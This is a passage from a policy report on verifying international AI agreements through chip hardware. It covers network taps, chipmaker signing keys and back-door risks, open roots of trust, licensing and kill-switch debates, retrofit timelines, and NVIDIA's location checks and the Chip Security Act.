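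Both kinds of device could be added to chips already in use. Their designers could also put security before speed and make them simple enough for both sides to examine. The working paper proposes a single open design for everyone, scans of the devices, complete disassembly of a random sample, and strict limits on what each device can send out. Without these measures, the prover would have to worry that the verifier had built the devices to spy on its data center.

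*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further and tries to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. Its network tap would work as follows:

1. A passive splitter divides the light in a fiber-optic cable, so that the tap receives a copy of the traffic. The splitter contains no electronics that could hide a program, and both sides can inspect it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data.
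3. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data.
4. The data goes into a sealed set of computers inside the prover's facility. They check it against the hashes, test whether it fits the declared work, and release an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

Each side would use its own processors for the important steps and compare the results with the other's. The draft proposes this because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A cheating prover would have to stop the verifier's devices and replace their output with plausible hashes, because the verifier would notice a gap. The prover could practice in secret on copies of the equipment, but it would have to defeat every layer at once each time it cheated.

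Outside devices also have serious limits. A tap is easiest to place between servers, but there it misses whatever the GPUs inside a server send one another. Tapping all the traffic would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some of which share a package with the AI chip. A tap is also useful only if the verifier's analysis can read the traffic. Blackwell's encrypted links improve the on-chip evidence, but they would make a tap useless unless the prover shared the keys with the analysis system.

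The number of sensors needed is another obstacle. Precise checks might need one for every AI chip, and NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack of servers would be far cheaper but less accurate. Computing that outside measurements can't account for also becomes more dangerous as chips multiply and developers learn to train capable models with less compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers these methods most suitable for the early years of an agreement, when a small share of undeclared computing matters less.

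Using a tap doesn't remove the need to guard hardware against its owner, because the tap would sit in the prover's building for years, and dedicated security devices have a poor record too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that nobody will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state hasn't tampered with a device, if anyone ever can. Its system would therefore need cameras, sensors or even vetted guards watching the equipment all the time, as well as random inspections. The draft aims for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install, but engineers still have to build it and test it against attacks.

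## Who holds the signing keys

Researchers proposed network taps partly because two rival states might never agree on a processor that both could trust. The features already in AI chips require that kind of trust, because the evidence they produce traces back to the manufacturer. Using them for governance therefore assumes that both states can rely on the manufacturer.

### Where an H100's evidence ends

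An H100's chain of certificates ends at one that NVIDIA signed itself, and NVIDIA also does most of the other jobs behind an attestation. Nobody has shown that it misused any of them, but a verifier has to consider what each one would allow:

| NVIDIA's job | What a dishonest NVIDIA could do |
|---|---|
| Signs the firmware | Sign a version that skips weight snapshots, or one that copies a prover's secrets |
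| Runs the root certificate authority | Certify a key kept on an ordinary computer, which could then sign false reports |
| Publishes the reference values | List the hash of bad firmware as acceptable |
| Answers queries about revoked certificates | Keep vouching for a chip whose key has leaked, or reject a sound chip |
| Runs the main checking service | Pass a report that should fail |

A verifier can take over some of these jobs by checking reports on its own machine and keeping its own list of acceptable hashes. It can also use another company's service, such as the one from Intel (2026) that checks H100 and B200 GPUs together with the CPU. Any checker other than NVIDIA still has to start from NVIDIA's certificates.

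NVIDIA says it keeps no copy of a chip's private key. If so, it couldn't imitate an existing chip, but it could certify a new key. To guard against this, the verifier could record every chip's public key in the chip directory before the chip reaches its owner. The verifier would then notice a later report under a different identity key.

Only NVIDIA can sign the firmware for its GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe how this held back earlier research. Graviton, a 2018 academic proposal for confidential computing on GPUs, required changes to the processor that handles a GPU's commands, but it could only be tested by emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. A government that wanted to add weight snapshots to the H100 would likewise need NVIDIA to sign the code, and probably to write it.

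### When the chipmaker helps the prover

Shavit, who raised the possibility of such collusion, thought that confidence in the firmware might matter most when the provers are powerful states.

If China wanted to check an American developer's H100s under a treaty, NVIDIA could help the developer cheat by signing a special firmware version for that developer alone. The special version's hash would differ from the hash of the firmware on everyone else's chips, so China would notice if it kept its own list of accepted hashes.

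A back door in the version that everyone runs would be much harder to find. For example, the firmware could skip a snapshot whenever a certain number appeared at a certain place in memory. Every chip would report the expected hash, and only somebody who read the code could discover the back door. Even then, it might look like an accident, similar to the development code left in the driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit in 2021.

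To rule out a back door, China would need the source code and a reproducible build, a procedure that produces the same file whoever runs it. CENSUS used one to check the Intel program that signs the CPU's reports. Intel's instructions fix the version of every tool, but CENSUS warned that reusing an older build environment could still change the result. NVIDIA would have to offer something similar for the H100's firmware.

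How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. An American regulator that suspects an American developer can demand NVIDIA's source code, question its engineers and punish it for lying, so the fifth premise is reasonable in that case. China would have none of these powers over NVIDIA. If American inspectors were checking H100s in China, they would have less reason to doubt NVIDIA, but the Chinese owners would have to install firmware from a company based in a rival state. The two countries' positions would be reversed for Chinese-made chips.

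A prover's fear of spying is easier to address than a verifier's fear of a hidden switch. The prover can keep its chips off the internet and let inspectors take away only the logged hashes. It has a saved copy of each weight shard, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that they contain nothing else. These measures would not protect it from firmware that stopped the chips from working.

### What outside researchers could check

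CENSUS's main concerns about trust involve the host processor, whose report is the part of the evidence that can cover a training program. The first is that Intel can sign reports itself. Normally a device creates its own key pair and sends only the public key for certification, so the certificate authority never has the private key. Intel's certification service, however, can derive the private key that authenticates a processor's reports. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still pass every check. CENSUS called this unlikely, but used it to show how one-sided the power to sign is.

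The other concerns are about how much an outsider has to accept without checking:

- Intel's checking service returns a signed verdict. A client who doesn't compare it with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests, which it considered innocent and reported to Intel, and took it as proof that the risk was real.
- The CPU's report has a field that should identify who signed Intel's isolation software. The field was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel was the signer. An outsider therefore couldn't confirm the signer cryptographically.
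- Anyone relying on Google's closed start-up firmware has to accept it blindly or do a great deal of reverse engineering.

Gu and colleagues found similar problems with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's public documents mention the H100's security processors mainly in diagrams and don't define their exact functions. Its patents contain more detail, but in abstract legal language meant to cover many possible products. NVIDIA has open-sourced parts of its driver and its attestation tools, but most of the rest is inside the chip or available only as compiled programs. The system is also complicated because NVIDIA added the new protections to older software in which data reaches the GPU by several routes.

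The open driver let Gu and colleagues observe much of what passed between the CPU and the GPU, including 1,588 types of command whose names they found in NVIDIA's development kit. They couldn't observe what the firmware did with those commands. A back door of the kind that worried Shavit would be in firmware they couldn't read, so their study provides no evidence of one and only weak evidence against it.

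### Open-source roots of trust

Shavit suggested that AI chip makers use open-source hardware roots of trust, so that a suspicious verifier could examine the design for back doors. He gave Google's OpenTitan project and Caliptra as examples.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chipmaker can build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller. Version 1.0, released in February 2024, provided identity, measurement and attestation, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project. Version 2.0 added vendor-controlled secure boot in April 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, but anyone can attend the meetings and contribute code.

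The project publishes its specification, as well as its firmware and the hardware code that defines the circuit. Auditors have reviewed both the hardware code and the firmware under an Open Compute Project program. Greater openness was one of the founders' aims, and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft cited a need for "greater transparency and consistency of low-level hardware security" in an Open Compute Project announcement.

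With Caliptra, a foreign government could read how the chip checks signatures, search for ways to extract its keys, and compile the published firmware itself. Open code would still leave it with three problems:

- **The manufactured chip may differ from the design.** Someone could alter the circuit between the published code and the finished product. Finding the change would mean examining chips physically. Shavit considered supply-chain attacks of this kind a major global issue that went beyond his proposal.
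- **The vendor still signs.** Publishing the code that checks signatures doesn't change who can produce valid ones.
- **Most of the chip stays closed.** In the basic arrangement, the chip's own root of trust measures its firmware and sends the results to Caliptra. If that closed part sends a false measurement, Caliptra will record it. A larger version, the Caliptra Subsystem, gives chipmakers the parts for a complete root of trust and can load chip-specific firmware itself. But the code that takes weight snapshots would still belong to the GPU's own firmware, which the chipmaker may keep secret.

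It is unclear which AI chips, if any, contained Caliptra or OpenTitan by late 2026. Based on conversations with engineers in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they bought for their data centers. Google later told Dark Reading that it was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers on theirs, including GPUs.

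Descriptions of particular AI chips are less specific. AMD's MI455X, a data-center GPU from 2026, has a "silicon root of trust" according to Jon Peddie Research, which doesn't identify the design. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, an article on roots of trust in AI accelerators, compares NVIDIA's Hopper, Google's TPU v5p (which relies on Google's Titan security chip) and Microsoft's Cerberus. All three are the companies' own systems. The TPU example strengthens the claim that chips other than NVIDIA's had roots of trust, but it gives little information about how a rival state could check them.

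Engineers are also working to reduce the vendor's sole control over chip identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October 2026 conference talk on a specification that would let data-center operators and their tenants install their own certificates. The chip would generate a new key pair and sign a request that ties the new key to its existing identity and measured firmware. A verifier could use the same method to issue its own certificate to every chip in its directory. The first enrollment would still depend on the identity that the manufacturer supplied.

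Another talk at the conference proposes a public log of firmware packages that companies can add to but can't delete from. The proposal covers the server's remote-maintenance controller, not the GPU. If chipmakers kept such a log for GPU firmware and verifiers rejected any firmware missing from it, NVIDIA couldn't secretly sign a special version for one prover. Somebody would still have to inspect the code to find a back door in the logged version.

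### The dispute over back doors and kill switches

The proposals would use a chipmaker's keys for different purposes. The CNAS and RAND designs include operating licenses. Shavit mainly wanted evidence, and he tried to limit what it revealed about the prover's weights and data. He left personal computers out of the system and noted that, in arms control, the strictest possible checks may make countries less likely to comply.

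Shavit also saw a benefit for the countries being checked. The United States justified its October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China partly by the risk that the chips would help to develop weapons or violate human rights. He thought the two governments might avoid or reverse such restrictions if they agreed on permitted uses and could verify compliance.

The main objection from industry is NVIDIA's 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. NVIDIA pointed out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and wrote that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, which was designed to give the government access to users' messages through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found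 flaws in the system, and according to NVIDIA the access itself undermined users' confidence.

NVIDIA also rejected the comparison with features for finding or erasing a phone remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. The company supports monitoring and diagnostic software if users know about it and consent.

These arguments are strongest against licensing. Someone who stole the licensing keys or took over the server might be able to stop thousands of chips at once. The Clipper comparison fits Shavit's design less well, since the verifier would hold no key to the prover's data. But his logging would have to be compulsory, because an owner who could switch it off could cheat. Compulsory logging would fail NVIDIA's test of user control, even if every owner knew about it.

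NVIDIA's firmware-signing key is already the kind of single point of failure that the company warns about. Anyone who had the key could sign firmware that disabled a GPU, though they would still have to get the owner to install it. Whether GPUs remain free of a kill switch therefore depends partly on what NVIDIA is willing to sign, which foreign customers can't easily check.

China's internet regulator raised this problem in July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a data-center chip intended for the Chinese market, and asked the company to explain "backdoor security risks" and provide documents. In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The quoted passage doesn't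 include the experts' names or any technical details. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA denied its chips have any back door that would allow remote control.

The episode is weak evidence about the H20, because the regulator may have had political or commercial motives, but it is better evidence of how a state might react to firmware from a chipmaker in a rival country. China suspected a hidden control before any agreement required one, and NVIDIA could offer little in reply except its own assurances.

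### Where verification becomes remote control

Verification and remote disabling need many of the same parts, including signed firmware, a protected key and a root of trust, but they carry different risks of abuse. A dishonest verifier could make false accusations or learn something it shouldn't, while a dishonest controller of an off switch could shut down a data center during a crisis.

A system built for verification can still acquire an off switch through its details:

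- **Waiting for a reply.** If chips have to wait for the verifier's server to acknowledge each hash, as in one version of Shavit's design, they stop working when the server stops answering.
- **Approving code.** Under his stricter option for finding the weights, whoever runs the server that approves programs could refuse to approve any.
- **Requiring a valid report.** NVIDIA can revoke an H100's certificate today, and the chip will fail attestation but can still do ordinary work. If firmware required a successful attestation before each job, revoking the certificate would disable the chip.

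Shavit's other version avoids the first problem by storing the hashes in the chip's own memory until an inspector reads them. The chip then needs no connection to the verifier and keeps working if the verifier withdraws from the agreement, but the prover has to let inspectors examine its chips.

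## How long retrofitting was assumed to take

The sixth premise is that, even if two rival states both accepted NVIDIA as the signer, NVIDIA could write the logging firmware and get it onto enough chips before anyone needed it. Published estimates run from three months to about eight years, largely because they cover different work. Writing and signing firmware takes a software team, while adding a circuit to a chip means waiting for a new design to reach the factory. If old chips can't get the feature, the verifier also has to wait until newer chips have made them unimportant.

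### The 18 months in the CNAS report

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security, above all against tampering, with "as little as 18 months" of technical effort and at most four years. This estimate covers engineering by companies that have already decided to do the work. It excludes the time needed to persuade or compel them and the years their older products stay in use.

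CNAS expected that chipmakers could send exported chips a firmware update with a simpler, early form of operating license much earlier, as an extra precaution for sales to places where smuggling was likely. It expected that developing and deploying its mechanisms overall would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

Later writers have attributed longer timelines to the same report. Ansari cites it for 18 months to 4 years of development, plus another 4 years until enough chips have the mechanisms. The summary on CNAS's website gives only the development figure. A Forecasting AI Futures blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, instead cites the report for months for firmware measures and 4 to 8 years for developing fully tamper-proof chips. Both accounts end at eight years, so they may come from the same number. But protected chips would start to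 leave the factory within four years on Ansari's reading, while on the blog's reading that could take eight, and only then would they begin to replace older ones.

### A license delivered by firmware update

The shortest estimates concern offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an unused allowance from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that NVIDIA or another maker could deliver as a firmware update. His license is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a license number. The chip uses it as follows:

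1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its protected memory for a license.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the license is for this chip, and confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the license as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts the allowance down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

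Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. In the best case, the firmware could be on new and previously sold chips within 12 months, and a more secure hardware version could follow on new chips in two to four years. He took the idea of licensing from both the CNAS and RAND papers but cited only CNAS for the hardware timetable.

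He thought the work was probably simpler than NVIDIA's cryptocurrency mining limit, because the firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of job from another. But taking weight snapshots is harder than counting cycles, so his three-month estimate can't be applied to Shavit's logging.

An update of this kind works only on a chip that rejects unsigned firmware, refuses older versions and has some memory that the owner can't alter. Petrie inferred that the H100 has all three because NVIDIA's product brief mentions rollback protection. But the passage he quotes is about firmware stored on the card, and the GSP's firmware comes with the driver.

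A chip could also run out of memory for recording used licenses. Petrie suggested using spare fuses, and guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with monthly licenses but less than two with weekly ones.

The 12-month timeline also depends on owners installing the update. Petrie proposed requiring it by law, or making it a condition of future export approvals or of the warranty. Shavit warned that many older chips lacked the necessary features. These chips may have nothing to update, in which case the verifier would have to wait for owners to replace them.

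A licensing update is also weak against physical attacks, though Petrie thought these would be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes firmware as quicker but tamper-resistant hardware as more secure.

### Adding a second processor

A verifier could avoid depending on the chip's own security by putting a separate device beside it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of this idea FlexHEG. A guarantee processor watches the AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. The guarantee processor could be a simple, published design that both sides can inspect, because it contains none of the AI chip's trade secrets.

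Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compared several places to put the processor. It could go in a spare slot in the server or replace an existing part. Their preferred choice was the network card, through which AI chips exchange data with other servers. A modified card could count a whole run's operations, which the records of individual servers can't easily do:

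1. Each card keeps a log of every chip whose results have reached it, with the highest operation count it has seen for each.
2. When the card sends data to another chip, it attaches the log.
3. The receiving card adds any chips it didn't know about and raises any counts that have grown.

The log's separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, though the two have done only 3,000. With a log, it can identify 2,000 of the incoming operations as its own. Petrie and Aarne calculated that a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

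A developer might still save a model and load it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the card could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had approved the data's hash, or it could make the developer wait before using the data. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations and the wait were three months, reaching 10^27 operations through successive runs would take more than two years.

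Petrie and Aarne thought a third party could develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers in one to three years, drawing on the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. They estimated that the enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40. The whole program might cost $10 million to $100 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. Forecasting AI Futures, citing a FlexHEG report, gives two to four years until deployment if integration goes smoothly.

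Retrofitting has its own weaknesses. An attacker can separate an added device from the chip more easily than a built-in one. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocks other devices from reading a GPU's memory directly, so the company might have to change that mode to accommodate an added security device. Data-center operators would also have to accept the new parts.

### Building it into the chip

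Putting the guarantee processor on the main chip makes its signals harder for attackers to intercept, but it requires a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed that adding this change to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. They added 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, a figure based on research by the institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chipmaker starts work.

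*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic, estimating two to five years to introduce new chips and for them to fill the world's stock. Two years is less than Petrie and Aarne allow for replacement alone. The two estimates may be based on different assumptions about how many old chips can remain.

Embedded off-switches, which spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, also can't be deployed until new chips are made. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs to work. It generates a random 128-bit number and lets the circuit run only after receiving a license signed for that number. An owner can't reuse an old license because the numbers practically never repeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the chance of matching an earlier license at about 10^−25. The design therefore doesn't need the record of used licenses that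 takes up fuses in Petrie's firmware version.

The table compares the four routes:

| Route | Estimated time | Can it reach chips already sold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware update | 3 months for a proof of concept, 12 months to deploy at best | Yes, if they have the necessary security features | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Separate processor and enclosure added to servers | 1 to 3 years | Yes | An attacker may detach the device from the chip |
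| Guarantee processor built into the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including replacement of old chips | No | Needs the chipmaker's help and is harder for outsiders to audit |
| Embedded off-switches | At least a new chip generation | No | Thousands of exposed blocks with little room for physical defenses |

Only two of these would produce evidence about training. Both licensing designs control whether a chip may run, and a verifier could use a count of used cycles to determine how long the chip had run, but not what it had computed.

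### How quickly old chips lose importance

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has the feature, and nobody scraps the old ones. If the world's total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, it will be g^t times as large after t years. The old chips still supply the same amount, so their share of the total is g^(−t).

The result depends heavily on g. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, which means g = 4. The world's stock of chips may well grow more slowly, so the table also shows g = 2, which is only an assumption. The table compares a feature that becomes standard in January 2027 with one that becomes standard two years later.

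| Growth per year | Feature standard from | Share of old chips, January 2030 | Share of old chips, January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | January 2027 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 times | January 2029 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2 times | January 2027 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | January 2029 | 50% | 12.5% |

A two-year delay postpones every later milestone by two years and leaves more computing power without the feature for as long as the affected chips keep working. The amount is 16 times as large if g is 4 and four times as large if g is 2. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the same point without the arithmetic, and considers approaches that need major chip design changes less promising for that reason.

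Shavit's expectation that old chips would lose importance is correct for a rule that covers only the largest runs of the day, but it's less reassuring for a rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose that owners keep four million chips as fast as an H100 that never get the feature. The 30-day run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations from the earlier example needs about 49,000 of them, or 1.2%. They could still do that run in 2032, however small their share of the world's computing power had become.

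The formula also assumes that every chipmaker takes part. If manufacturers that left out the feature supplied 10% of new computing power, the share of chips without it would never fall below 10%. Ansari warns that this problem could grow. Hardware rules are practical partly because a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the mechanisms.

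### What NVIDIA had released by December 2026

By late 2026 NVIDIA had shown how quickly it could add one governance function. In December 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* described new software that lets data-center customers see where their GPUs are, and reported that it contained no kill switch. On its blog, NVIDIA described the software as "opt-in".

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. NVIDIA will also send people to check on site, *Buying Nvidia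 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported (Udinmwen, 2026).

The check uses the same kind of factory-installed identity as attestation. According to the Vietnamese news site CafeF, in *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The software collects readings from the server, including power use, temperature, hardware status, system settings and network delay.
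2. It signs them with the certificate that NVIDIA gave the GPU during manufacturing.
3. It sends them to NVIDIA's attestation server.
4. NVIDIA and the Commerce Department compare the result with the data center named in the export license.

Network delay shows the maximum distance between a chip and a server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers the server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Its owner can slow the answer down, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. This gives a verifier evidence of the chip's location, which the H100's ordinary attestation report lacks.

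NVIDIA went from an optional service to a requirement in just under a year, without changing its chips. That fits the shorter estimates and is good evidence that existing features can support a new governance function. But this function is easier than logging, because the software sends readings that a server can collect anyway, and none of them reveals which weights or data are in the chip. The requirement also leaves out American cloud companies, so it doesn't cover many of the developers that a treaty on training would.

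### The Chip Security Act

Congress was meanwhile considering a law requiring checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

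The sponsors said that the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, disagreed in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said to him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America summarized the interview in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that NVIDIA had put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. The software it made compulsory about two weeks later makes his account more believable.

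*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections at the customer's site would count.

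The bill can set a one-year deadline only because it asks for techniques that already exist. Rehman, who has no legal training, objected that it doesn't require inspections to be random, so an owner with advance notice could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The same weakness would undermine Shavit's scheme, which depends on the prover not knowing which chips inspectors will choose.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed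 a defense bill every year for half a century. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027.

### Work on training logs had not started

Nobody appears to have shipped an AI chip that logs training for an outside verifier. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that on-chip compute metering and cryptographic proof of training compliance didn't yet exist in a form good enough for governance. NVIDIA had extended its confidential-computing mode to Blackwell and later chips, but this protects a customer's work and doesn't keep records for an inspector.

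The FlexHEG proposal had also slowed down. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, its projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. That funding was less than half of the lowest budget Petrie and Aarne later suggested. The blog reported that no FlexHEG project was active when the post was written, though start-ups such as Tamper Sec were developing physical protection that owners could add to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so it could go into the huge data centers planned for 2025 to 2030.

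Almost three years after CNAS published its estimate of 18 months to 4 years, no product existed. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because CNAS was estimating how long leading firms would need once they started working on the problem, and no chipmaker had publicly begun work on logging for a treaty. If one started in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's range for a guarantee processor built into the chip would put completion between September 2030 and late 2034.
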